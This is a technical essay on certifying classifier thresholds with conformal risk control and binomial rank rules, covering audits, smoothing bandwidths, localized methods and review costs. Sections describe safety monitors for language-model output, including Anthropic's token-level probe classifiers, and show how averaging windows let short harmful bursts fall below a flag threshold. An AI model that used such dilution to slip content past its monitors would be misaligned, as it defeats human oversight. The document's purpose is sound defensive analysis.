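Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from $n$ labelled items and one future item. For a miss rate, all $n+1$ items are risky. Let $L_i(t)$ be 1 if item $i$ scores below the threshold $t$, so that the classifier misses it, and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat R_n(t)$ be the observed miss rate in the sample. The operator takes the highest threshold that satisfies

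$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(t)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

If the sample contains $m$ misses, the left side equals $(m+1)/(n+1)$. The correction amounts to adding the future item to the sample and assuming the worst case, that the classifier misses it.

To see why this works, suppose someone could also see the future item and picked $t'$, the highest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ items is at most $\alpha$. The future item's loss can't exceed 1, so every threshold that passes the operator's test also meets this condition. The operator's threshold $\hat t$ is therefore no higher than $t'$, and since a lower threshold never misses more, $L_{n+1}(\hat t)\le L_{n+1}(t')$.

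Exchangeability does the rest. The choice of $t'$ depends on the $n+1$ items as a group and not on which of them came last. Given the group, each item is equally likely to be the future one, so the expected loss on the future item at $t'$ is just the group's average loss there, which is at most $\alpha$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat t)]\le\alpha,$$

where the expectation runs over both the calibration sample and the future item.

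If $1/(n+1)$ is larger than $\alpha$, no threshold passes, so the operator flags everything. The loss can be a fraction as well as a yes or no, such as the fraction of a tumour's pixels that a segmentation model misses. But it must move in only one direction as the threshold increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

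### How far one threshold can stray

Suppose the scores are continuous and the risky items are independent draws. For each sampled item, take the share of all risky items in the population that score below it. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because a tenth of items fall in the bottom tenth, and so on. If the threshold is the $k$-th lowest sampled score, the true miss rate $L$ is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers, which has a known distribution:

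$$L\sim\text{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k),\qquad \mathbb{E}[L]=\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The probability that $L$ exceeds any value $x$ is the rank rule's binomial sum with $x$ in place of $\alpha$. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) describe a single deployment as one draw from the distribution of $L$. The average guarantee constrains only the mean of that distribution.

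With 100 risky items and a 10% target, the average rule allows nine misses, since $(9+1)/101$ is 9.9%, so it sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest risky score. The true miss rate then follows a Beta(10, 91) distribution. It averages 9.9%, but it exceeds 10% in about 45% of calibration samples and exceeds 15% in about 5.5% of them. An operator who calibrates once gets one of these miss rates until the next calibration. The table compares the average rule with the rank rule at a failure probability of 5%.

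| Risky items in sample | Rule | Misses allowed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% | Rate exceeded in 5% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Average | 2 | 9.7% | 41% | 19.5% |
| 30 | Rank | 0 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | Average | 9 | 9.9% | 45% | 15.2% |
| 100 | Rank | 4 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | Average | 99 | 10.0% | 48% | 11.6% |
| 1,000 | Rank | 84 | 8.5% | 4.9% | 10.0% |

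More labels make the average rule's overshoots smaller, but the chance of one rises towards a half because the rule keeps the average miss rate as close to the target as it can. The rank rule's extra safety margin also shrinks. With 1,000 risky items, it allows 84 misses, while the average rule allows 99.

Simulation gives similar figures. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, drew calibration samples of 100 and counted errors over 100 later items, with a target error rate of 10%. Under the average rule, the error rate exceeded the target in 40.75% of runs. A corrected rule, designed to keep the chance of exceeding the target at 10%, exceeded it in 9.6% of runs. A general-purpose bound reduced that figure to 0.04%, which is much more conservative than required.

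Angelopoulos and colleagues report the same sort of spread in their own experiments, although they present the results as evidence that the method works. They used 1,000 images of gut polyps to cap the fraction of polyp pixels missed at 10%, measured the result on 781 other images, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The mean was 9.87%, as promised. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so if the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits came out above 10%. (Some of that spread comes from measuring on only 781 images.)

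The problem is worse when the calibration set is small. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) worked with a model that names the tissue type in images of colon tissue and returns several candidates when unsure. They wanted the candidates to include the right label 90% of the time. With calibration sets of ten cases, 19% of the calibration sets led to a rate below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta formula predicts. Researchers often advertise the average guarantee as valid for a calibration set of any size. Kladny and colleagues object that this assumes the model is recalibrated on new data before each round of use, while a clinic will calibrate once and then see many patients.

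If the operator is free to move the threshold, the rank rule can certify a 10% target with 30 risky items. Their other complaint, that guarantees for a single calibration become useful only with very large samples, is therefore too strong in that case, although they are right that the guarantees are not useful with ten items.

### What an auditor can refute

Suppose an auditor examines one deployed threshold and labels enough fresh risky items to establish that its true miss rate is 12%, when the operator's target was 10%. If the operator had certified that threshold, the certificate is false. The auditor also has grounds to suspect that something went wrong in the procedure, because with 100 risky items in the calibration sample, the rank rule produces miss rates above 12% only about 0.5% of the time.

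If the operator promised an average miss rate, the same finding does not refute that promise. The average rule yields a miss rate above 12% in about 23% of samples, and the operator can truthfully say that this was one of them.

A guarantee on the average miss rate, taken alone, rules out very little for any single threshold. If the average is 10%, Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean, allows a miss rate of 20% or more in up to half of all calibration samples. Knowing $n$ and $k$ gives a much tighter limit. If the threshold is the tenth-lowest of 100 scores, the Beta distribution gives a probability of about 0.2% that the miss rate exceeds 20%. An auditor who found such a rate could reasonably conclude that the sample was not a random draw from the deployed population, or that the operator had not followed the rule.

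Anyone who knows $n$ and $k$ can also convert one guarantee into the other. A threshold set at the tenth-lowest of 100 risky scores supports both "at most 10% on average" and "at most 15.2%, with 95% confidence". The headline number can therefore mislead. In Tong and colleagues' forecasts of mass killing, the average rule with a 10% target would pick exactly the threshold that they gave a 20% bound. The 10% target sounds twice as strict, but the threshold flags the same cases. The conversion works for plain misses but not for a graded loss such as missed pixels, where the spread around the average depends on the data and can't be calculated from $n$ and $k$ alone.

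To test an average promise directly, an auditor would need many independent calibrations. In the 100-item example the true miss rates have a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, so the mean over 100 calibrations would have a standard error of about 0.3. The auditor would also have to estimate each rate from a finite sample, which adds noise of its own. (*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the combined distribution, a Beta-Binomial.)

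A method's name doesn't show which guarantee the operator has given. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters unsupported claims out of the answers of vision-language models, uses the name "Conformal Risk Control" for a rule that is guaranteed to meet its target with probability $1-\delta$. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, gives both guarantees. It uses the average rule to limit hallucinated content and fixed-order testing to limit omissions, because the omission settings come from a two-dimensional grid that the average rule does not cover. If a hospital were told that both limits are "guaranteed", its guarantee on hallucinations would hold only on average, while its guarantee on omissions would apply to the settings in use. An auditor should ask for the formula and check whether it includes a failure probability $\delta$ over the calibration sample.

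### The case for the average

The average rule needs fewer labels. It can return a useful threshold from nine risky items for a 10% target, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%, compared with 29, 59 and 299 for the rank rule at 95% confidence. Where risky items are rare and each takes a hundred labels to find, an operator who can't find enough for the rank rule may still get a guarantee from the average rule.

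It also sets a higher threshold, so reviewers read less. Zwart gives some idea of the effect of the stronger guarantee, using twelve toxicity tests for chemicals in which a classifier returns both labels when the result is uncertain. With a 10% target and a 10% failure probability, the average number of labels per chemical was 1.41 under the average rule and 1.54 under the corrected rule.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) reports a larger difference for language models that may decline to answer. At a target of 15% errors among accepted answers, its average-style rule accepted 46.2% of answers on a conversational dataset and 58.7% on a medical one, about 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points more than a rule with a high-probability bound. This comparison probably overstates how much a high-probability guarantee reduces acceptance, for two reasons.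 First, the high-probability rule used Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for counts. Second, the error rate among accepted answers, like the false omission rate, can either rise or fall as the threshold increases, so the proof above does not apply, and Lin and Dong claim control only as the sample grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) offers an intermediate result, an approximate average guarantee when the calibration sample is large relative to the number of candidate settings.

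The argument for the average guarantee is strongest when an operator calibrates many times. Suppose a platform has 50 queues and sets each queue's threshold on a separate sample of 100 risky items. If the queues receive similar numbers of risky items, the platform will miss close to 9.9% of them overall, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. High and low miss rates offset each other across queues, so the average is the relevant number for anyone who cares about total misses. The rank rule would halve the misses but require more review on every queue. However, people served by a queue with a high miss rate are still subject to that rate until someone recalibrates the queue. Averaging across queues also doesn't help if all 50 samples share a fault, such as labellers who overlook the same kind of item.

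### Both rules on language-model output

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the two rules on monitors that watch a language model's output as it appears. After each step, a second model (the verifier) estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate drops below a fixed threshold, and the operator can then stop the model or call in a human. Scoring each complete output by its lowest estimate turns this into the familiar problem of thresholding a single score.

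In the main experiments they capped false alarms, the share of safe outputs that the monitor flags. One version of the monitor used conformal risk control. The other used the upper-bound rule of Bates and colleagues with a Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is slightly looser than the exact binomial. (For 100 items, a 10% target and 95% confidence it allows three errors, not four, so a little of the gap between the two versions comes from the bound.)

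The competing methods were two "e-valuators" from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025). At each step, an e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are if the output will fail than if it will succeed, and it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches a cut-off. The "anytime" version uses a fixed cut-off of $1/\alpha$. Probability theory justifies this cut-off if the ratio is exact, but in practice the ratio is estimated from data. The "PAC" version (for "probably approximately correct") takes the highest ratio from each successful calibration run, ranks these values, and picks one as the cut-off using the same binomial calculation as the rank rule.

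Schirmer and colleagues used three sets of data:

- Step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and by the much weaker Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A model trained to grade mathematical reasoning supplied the safety estimates.
- Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried over several turns to get harmful answers. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, supplied the estimates.
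- FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, with a verifier trained on that dataset to spot harm token by token.

The false alarm rate stayed within target except with the anytime e-valuator, which overshot on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10%. The average rule met its weaker guarantee. Each result on MATH comes from ten runs, which is not many for checking a high-probability guarantee. A rule that failed 15% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of completing ten independent runs without a failure.

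No method consistently had the highest power, the share of unsafe outputs caught. On the mathematics data, the average rule caught more wrong solutions than the upper-bound rule, as expected, and the upper-bound rule caught about as many as the PAC e-valuator. The anytime e-valuator caught the most at strict targets, but exceeded its false-alarm limit there. The PAC e-valuator did best on the red-teaming conversations, and the two simple thresholds did best on FineHarm. The choice of verifier affected power more than the choice of rule. Power came close to 100% on FineHarm and stayed below 80% on the red-teaming data. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics grader with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, power at a 30% false-alarm target fell from over 90% to about 50%.

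The simple thresholds were faster on all the datasets. On the mathematics problems, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the e-valuators took much longer. However, Schirmer and colleagues average each monitor's delay only over the unsafe outputs it caught, so a monitor that also catches some hard failures that develop late will look slower.

An appendix covers the miss rate, the share of unsafe outputs that never trigger an alarm. The same two rules apply, except that only unsafe calibration outputs count and the operator looks for the least sensitive threshold that meets the target. On the MATH solutions, both rules kept the miss rate at the target. Strict targets caused many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral. This calibration is also harder for a better model because it produces fewer wrong solutions. With 1,000 labelled problems, Mistral would produce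 about 740 and Claude only about 100.

Schirmer and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no existing monitor for language models guarantees a miss rate. They leave the e-valuators out of this experiment because, they say, these can control only false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues disagree, saying in a footnote that swapping the two hypotheses in their test would bound missed detections instead, though neither group reports trying this.

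## Smoothing bandwidths and other settings

Operators usually have to set more than a threshold. Many classifiers average scores over neighbouring items or moments before comparing the result with the threshold, and the operator chooses the width of that average. The width affects which risky items the classifier misses, so a certificate has to cover both settings.

### Kernels and bandwidths

A kernel is a function that gives each neighbour a weight according to its distance, and the bandwidth $h$ determines how far the weight extends. Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, define two common kernels. The box kernel gives a weight of 1 to everything within distance $h$ and 0 to everything beyond it. The Gaussian kernel falls away smoothly:

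$$K_h(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

In a stream of scores, the distance between two scores is the time between them. A moving average over the last $w$ scores uses a one-sided box kernel whose bandwidth is the window length $w$.

Distance can also mean how much two items' features differ. A classifier can then estimate an item's risk from the labelled items around it, with $y_i=1$ for a risky neighbour and 0 for a safe one:

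$$\hat r(x)=\frac{\sum_i K_h(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K_h(x,x_i)}.$$

Suppose an item has a risky neighbour at distance 1 and safe neighbours at distances 2 and 3. With the Gaussian kernel, its estimated risk is 81% at a bandwidth of 1 and 40% at a bandwidth of 3. A threshold of 50% therefore flags the item only at the bandwidth of 1.

The labelled neighbours have to come from a different set of items than the calibration sample. Otherwise each calibration item is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and its estimated risk approaches its own label as the bandwidth shrinks. The observed miss rate then falls to zero, no matter how poorly the classifier performs on new items.

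### What a window does to a burst

Suppose a classifier scores a conversation piece by piece and flags it if the average of the last $w$ scores ever reaches 0.5. Ordinary pieces score 0.1, but a harmful passage produces three scores of 0.9 in a row. With a window of three, the average peaks at 0.9. Longer windows also take in ordinary scores, so the peak drops to 0.58 with a window of five and 0.34 with ten, and any window longer than six misses the passage.

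Operators accept this dilution because smoothing removes false alarms. Suppose each score in a safe conversation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of jumping to 0.9 for no reason. Without smoothing, one jump flags the whole conversation. With a window of three, it takes two jumps close together to flag it, and with a window of five, it takes three. The results below are for safe conversations of 1,000 scores each.

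| Window | Peak average in the harmful burst | Burst caught at 0.5 | Safe conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0.90 | Yes | 63% |
| 3 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.58 | Yes | Under 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.34 | No | Practically none |

A window of five works here only because the burst lasts three scores. If it lasted two, the average would peak at 0.42 and the classifier would miss the burst. The right window depends on how long risky passages are, which the operator can learn only from labelled risky items.

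### A deployed classifier that averages its scores

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic that monitors exchanges with the Claude language model for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activations and needs very little compute, scores the text token by token. Suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier instead of a human reviewer, and the system refuses those whose combined score is too high.

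During training, the probe's scores are averages over 16 tokens, so that a spuriously high score on one token cannot flag an exchange. To test this smoothing, Cunningham and colleagues set every version of the probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that refusal rate, smoothing reduced the number of harmful answers that got through.

In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. The weight of each score in this average shrinks steadily as new ones arrive. If the scores in both averages have the same weighted average age, a burst of three scores of 0.9 among scores of 0.1 produces a peak of 0.25 in the 16-score window and 0.35 in the exponential average. Only the exponential average exceeds a threshold of 0.3, so a certificate for one does not apply to the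 other.

The system ran on production traffic for a month from December 2025 without acting on its results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. An earlier design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38% on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. Cunningham and colleagues built a version of that earlier design for comparison, and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the new design explains only part of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

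The evidence about misses comes instead from paid testers, who made about 198,000 attempts to get harmful answers and found one high-risk vulnerability, a strategy that worked on more than five of eight target questions. This is a count of successful strategies per attempt, not a miss rate, and the attempts are not a random sample of the traffic.

The system has at least four adjustable settings: the decay of the moving average, the threshold for escalation, the threshold for refusal, and the weights in the combined score (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger classifier). In an earlier experiment, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair of classifiers on the same test set they used to report results. Equal weights did almost as well for the best pair, so the bias is probably small there, but a certificate would still need fresh data or a correction for the bias.

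### Why a bandwidth has no safe end

Lowering a threshold never increases the number of misses, so an operator can start with the lowest threshold and work upwards. Windows have no such order, even when the threshold stays put. Take two scores of 0.9 with a single 0.1 between them, in a stream of 0.1s. The average peaks at 0.9, 0.5, 0.63 and 0.5 under windows of one, two, three and four. A threshold of 0.6 therefore catches the pattern, misses it, catches it again and misses it again. (The order returns if each window is twice as long as the last, because an average over four scores is the mean of two averages over two and can't exceed the larger.)

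An operator who changes the window will usually reset the threshold to keep the review load the same. The miss rate can then fall at first and rise later as the window lengthens. Suppose a bank scores each of a million accounts by the average of its last $w$ payment scores. Thieves control 10,000 of the accounts and made the last three payments on each. Payment scores are independent and normally distributed, and the thieves' payments score two standard deviations higher on average. Reviewers can check 50,000 accounts.

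| Payments averaged | Miss rate at a 5% review load |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 30 | 72% |

Averaging three payments cancels much of the noise, but averaging ten or thirty mixes the fraudulent payments with too many of the owner's normal ones. If the target is 20%, neither the shortest window nor the longest meets it. A test that tried the windows in a fixed order from either end would probably stop at the first one and never reach the acceptable windows in between.

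### What the usual bandwidth rules minimise

Statistical software offers automatic bandwidths, but these serve another purpose. Scott's rule, for a density estimated from $n$ values with standard deviation $\sigma$, is

$$h=1.06\,\sigma\,n^{-1/5}.$$

Silverman's rule uses a factor of 0.9 instead of 1.06 and a measure of spread that is less sensitive to outliers. Both rules are designed to minimise the average squared gap between the estimated and true densities when the true density is roughly bell-shaped. Neither rule uses labels, so changing every risky label to a safe one would not change the bandwidth.

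Cross-validation can choose the bandwidth that best predicts held-out labels. But the usual criterion is average error, which can favour a bandwidth that misses more risky items. Suppose 1% of items are risky. A wide bandwidth gives every risky item a score of 0.1 and every safe item 0.01. A narrow one gives half the risky items 0.9 and everything else 0. The mean squared error is 0.0082 for the wide bandwidth and 0.0051 for the narrow one, so cross-validation picks the narrow one. Yet the wide bandwidth catches every risky item and flags no safe ones at a threshold of 0.1, while the narrow bandwidth misses half the risky items at any threshold above zero.

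Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, found a similar mismatch when using kernels to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Bandwidths chosen by maximum likelihood often worked poorly, and a criterion designed for the task did better across several models and datasets. That criterion targets calibration error, so an operator who cares about misses would need a different one.

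*Adaptive KDE for Real-Time Thresholding* (Butvinik, Boateng and Hackmon, 2026) sets thresholds for financial-crime investigators' queues by estimating the density of incoming risk scores. An automatic rule (Sheather–Jones) sets the overall bandwidth by minimising an approximation to the error in the density estimate, and a second rule (Abramson's) narrows it where scores are crowded. The method first finds the threshold that would fill the investigators' capacity, then lowers it to the nearest valley, a dip in the density that persists across a range of bandwidths. If this lets in too many cases, the method trims the queue.

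When the threshold sits in a valley of the score density, small shifts in it change the review load less. In a queue of a million items, moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the load by about 20,000 items where the density is 2, but by only 2,000 where it is 0.2. Butvinik and colleagues report that, in tests on synthetic streams, their thresholds moved less than simple quantiles did and met capacity as reliably.

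A valley in the score density need not separate risky items from safe ones. When 1% of items are risky, the scores of the safe items almost entirely determine the density's shape. Butvinik and colleagues use no labels, make no claim about false positives, and report no uncertainty for their thresholds.

The method's bandwidth is easier to certify than a smoothing window because it affects only the threshold and leaves every item's score unchanged. An operator could use the rank rule on a labelled sample to certify a maximum threshold, then let the method choose any threshold below it. The limit would have to apply after trimming, because trimming drops the lowest-scoring cases and so raises the effective threshold. The certificate would hold only while the mix of items stayed the same, which is a serious limitation for a method designed to follow changing streams.

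### Certifying a bandwidth and a threshold together

The simplest valid approach is to choose the bandwidth on separate data, fix it, and treat the smoothed score like any other score. The rank rule then sets the threshold on the calibration sample at the full failure probability. The separate data can be old labeled examples or invented ones, and need not be a random sample of the current stream, because a badly chosen bandwidth gives reviewers more to read but does not invalidate the certificate.

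An operator who wants to compare bandwidths on the calibration sample itself can divide $\delta$ among all pairs of bandwidth and threshold, or test the pairs in an order fixed beforehand. Bandwidths have no natural order, so the operator could use separate data to order the pairs, starting with those that had the lowest miss rates there. The operator can also test the thresholds for each bandwidth in sequence, from the lowest up, and divide $\delta$ only by the number of bandwidths.

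The table shows how much these choices weaken the guarantee, at 95% overall confidence, when the calibration sample contains 299 risky items and the chosen setting misses none of them.

| How the operator chose the setting | Upper bound on the miss rate | Risky items needed to show 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth fixed beforehand or chosen on separate data | 1.0% | 299 |
| Five bandwidths, with a list of thresholds for each | 1.5% | 459 |
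| Five bandwidths and 20 thresholds, dividing $\delta$ over all 100 pairs | 2.5% | 757 |

Using separate data to choose the bandwidth also loosens the bound if the operator has to take that data from the same 299 risky items. Setting aside 104 of them would leave 195 for the certificate, and with no misses those would give a 1.5% bound, the same as correcting for five bandwidths. If a good choice needs more than about a third of the items, the correction gives a tighter bound.

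The operator can use unlabelled scores to shorten the list of candidates. For each bandwidth, the operator can find the threshold that gives the desired review load by counting flagged items in a separate unlabelled batch. Five bandwidths then produce five bandwidth-threshold pairs instead of a hundred. Correcting for five candidates still makes a good window more likely to fail. In the bank example, suppose the operator has 100 accounts known to be stolen and a target miss rate of 10%. The three-payment window has a true miss rate of 4%. It has a 58% chance of passing if it is the only candidate, but a 38% chance if the operator corrects for five, because the number of permitted misses drops from four to three.

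### Average guarantees without a one-way loss

Searching over bandwidths breaks the assumption behind conformal risk control that the loss moves in one direction. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* analyses an extreme example. There are $u$ unsafe settings, which all have the same true loss $p$, above the target, and make independent errors. One more setting is safe, with zero loss, and the rule uses it only if all the unsafe ones appear to fail. If each unsafe setting has a probability $q$ of appearing acceptable, the expected loss is

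$$p\left(1-(1-q)^u\right).$$

With 100 risky items, a target of 10% and a true miss rate of 15%, an unsafe setting has about a 5.5% chance of appearing acceptable. Searching over five unsafe settings gives an expected miss rate of 3.7%, which is within the target. Searching over twenty gives 10.2%, and over fifty gives 14.1%. In practice, different bandwidths produce many of the same errors, so searching normally does less damage than this, but the operator can't count on that.

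*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* shows that with $m$ settings in all and any losses between 0 and 1, the average exceeds the target by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}},$$

provided the last setting on the list meets the target and the items are independent draws. An operator can subtract this amount from the target beforehand, if the last setting also meets the lower target. With 10,000 items and 100 settings, the amount is 1.8 percentage points. With 299 risky items and five settings, it is 7.6 points, so it could not support a 1% target. Dividing $\delta$ among exact binomial tests gives a bound of 1.5% there if the chosen setting has no misses, and that bound applies to the setting in use. Most of the difference arises because the formula uses Hoeffding's inequality instead.

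Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead corrects for how unstable the choice is. He compares the rule run on $n$ items with a reference rule run on those items plus the future one. If leaving an item out raises the average loss on that item by at most $\beta$, and the reference rule has an expected loss of at most $\alpha-\beta$, then the operator's rule has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$. The argument works for settings with any number of dimensions, so it covers a bandwidth and a threshold together. Finding $\beta$ is difficult. For classifiers that decline to answer when unsure, Angelopoulos suggests resampling the data to estimate the quantity that determines $\beta$, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

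*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* tested the two corrections on everyday photographs, using a loss that penalises an object detector both for missing objects and for reporting too many. The target loss was 33%, with 2,500 calibration images and 200 thresholds. The test loss exceeded the target in about 48% of 3,000 random splits with the uncorrected rule, 45% with the stability correction and 1% with the correction for the number of settings.

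The mean loss stayed close to 33% under both rules, so the first two figures do not show that an average guarantee failed. The 1% figure is not evidence for the theorem either, because the condition for the exact guarantee appears not to hold. The correction lowers the target to about 29%, but the estimated loss of the last setting on the list was 32%.

### Thresholds that vary from item to item

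A classifier can meet a 5% miss-rate target overall and still miss half of a rare kind of risky item. Localized conformal prediction is meant to prevent this by giving each new item its own threshold, calculated mostly from calibration items that resemble it. Hore and Barber explain that no method can give an exact guarantee at every combination of continuous features without returning useless answers. Localized methods are therefore designed to give guarantees over neighbourhoods, such as patients within a five-year age range.

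For a queue, the method would weight each risky calibration item by its closeness to the new item and set the threshold so that only a share $\alpha$ of the weight lies below it. It would count the new item as a miss, as conformal risk control does. The bandwidth determines how many calibration items substantially affect the threshold.

Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, proves that replacing equal weights with local ones, without any other change, can break even the overall guarantee. In one constructed example with ten features, sets of possible answers designed to include the right answer 95% of the time include it only about 49% of the time in large samples. Guan restores the guarantee by adjusting the target level for each new item, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also describes as necessary.

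Guan's theorem allows the kernel to depend on the features of the calibration items and the new item, but not on the items' order or labels. An operator may therefore choose a bandwidth by looking at how the items cluster, but may not try several and keep the one with the best error rate on the calibration sample. That choice would use the calibration items' labels but not the new item's, so the new item would no longer be exchangeable with them.

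Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, acknowledge this problem in their own method for predicting time series. They pick the bandwidth that gives the narrowest intervals with adequate coverage on part of the calibration data, which they say violates their theory's assumption of fixed weights. They also widen the bandwidth when too few past observations carry weight. They can't tell from their project records whether they set the cut-off for "too few" before or after seeing a key result, so they treat the rule as an after-the-fact choice. On nine public series, they found no case where their method was the better option.

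Choosing the bandwidth on separate data avoids the problem. *Conformal prediction with localization* (2019) tunes it on an independent sample. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) chooses the kernel and the bandwidth on the training data, before using any calibration outcomes.

Small bandwidths then leave few examples near each new item. If an item at zero distance has a weight of 1, the calibration weights around a new item must add up to at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for the method to return a finite threshold. That is 9 for a 10% target, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. Conformal risk control needs the same minimum numbers of risky items overall, but here the operator needs that many in every neighbourhood. A sample of 299 risky items spread evenly over 30 distinct kinds would have about ten of each, which is enough for a 10% target but only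 about half of what a 5% target requires.

Even when the weights add up to enough, a few items may dominate. The effective sample size measures this. For weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Ten equally weighted neighbours count as ten, but if one carries 90% of the weight and the others share the rest, the ten count as only 1.2.

The shortage grows quickly with the number of features. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (Conrad, Isaev and colleagues, 2026) bounds the local error of a randomised version of the method by a sum of terms. One term grows with the bandwidth, because distant items may behave differently. The others grow as the local sample shrinks. The paper's lower bound on the size of that sample is proportional to $nh^d$ for bandwidth $h$ and $d$ features, so with five features, halving the bandwidth divides the lower bound by 32.

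Delbianco and Tohmé show that localization can raise coverage for the worst-served people when there is enough data. They predict how much a treatment will change one person's outcome, and aim for 90% of their intervals to contain the true effect. In simulations with 20 features, methods with one overall calibration covered between 58% and 87% of cases in the worst-served tenth of the population. Localization raised this to 98% with intervals of similar length, but 4.7% of the intervals were infinite. In a queue, an infinite interval would mean sending the item to a reviewer whatever its score. On a benchmark with little local data, their procedure fell back to a single calibration for everyone.

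## What the bound costs in human review

An operator who has committed to a target miss rate $\alpha$ wants the smallest review load that still meets it. With $B(t)$ for the review load at threshold $t$ and $U(t)$ for an upper bound on the miss rate there, the problem is

$$\min_t\; B(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(t)\le\alpha.$$

$B(t)$ is a count, so only $U(t)$ requires labels. The load falls as the threshold rises, so the best threshold for a single score is the highest one the operator can certify. The rank rule returns this threshold.

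### Capping misses or pricing them

Another approach assigns a cost to each outcome and minimises the total. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds up the expected loss on documents that the system accepts without human review, the loss that remains after review, and the cost of the review. It also caps the share of documents that reviewers have to read.

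In the simplest version, a review costs $c_R$, a miss costs $c_M$, and reviewers make no mistakes. Reviewing an item whose risk is $p$ then saves $p\,c_M$ on average, so the operator should flag it when $p\ge c_R/c_M$. If a review costs \$2 and a missed fraud \$400, the threshold is a risk of 0.5%. A false alarm here costs only the wasted review, but if flagging a payment also freezes the customer's card, the calculation must include the cost of the freeze.

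Prices on errors work well when losses are in money and add up, as card fraud losses mostly do. They are harder to set for security alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses cost-sensitive thresholds because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed attack, but the threshold still depends on how much less. The method also needs calibrated scores at the low end of the scale, and it puts no limit on the miss rate. A cap on that rate needs neither prices nor calibration, and it suits an operator who has promised a customer or regulator a limit.

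### Clearing, reviewing and acting automatically

Some systems also handle the highest-scoring items without a reviewer. Muric and Minton analyse this design, which has two thresholds. The system clears items that score below the lower threshold, sends those between the two to reviewers, and acts automatically on those above the upper one, for instance by blocking a payment. The review load is the number of items that score between the thresholds.

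In the running example of a million items, 10,000 of them risky, the threshold flags 50,000. If 99% of the 8,000 highest-scoring items are risky, blocking those 8,000 automatically cuts the review load from 5% to 4.2% of all items but wrongly blocks 80 safe ones. The classifier still misses 500 risky items, because only the lower threshold determines which items it clears.

Muric and Minton found in simulations that the number of risky items caught depended on the lower threshold and comparatively little on the upper one. This follows from their definition of a caught item, which includes every risky item above the lower threshold, whether a person or the system catches it, although they attribute the result to scores clustering near 0 and 1. An operator who maximises that count within a review budget could set both thresholds near zero and block everything. A limit on wrongful blocks prevents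 this.

Muric and Minton also consider counting all correct decisions, in which case reviewers should read the items whose risk is closest to 50%. If a miss costs more than a wrongful block, reviewers should focus on items with lower risk. Reviewing an item with risk $p$ saves the expected cost of the better automatic decision, $\min\{p\,c_M,\,(1-p)\,c_F\}$, where $c_M$ is the cost of a miss and $c_F$ is the cost of a wrongful block. This saving is largest at $p=c_F/(c_F+c_M)$. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a wrongful block, the items most worth reading have a risk of 1%.

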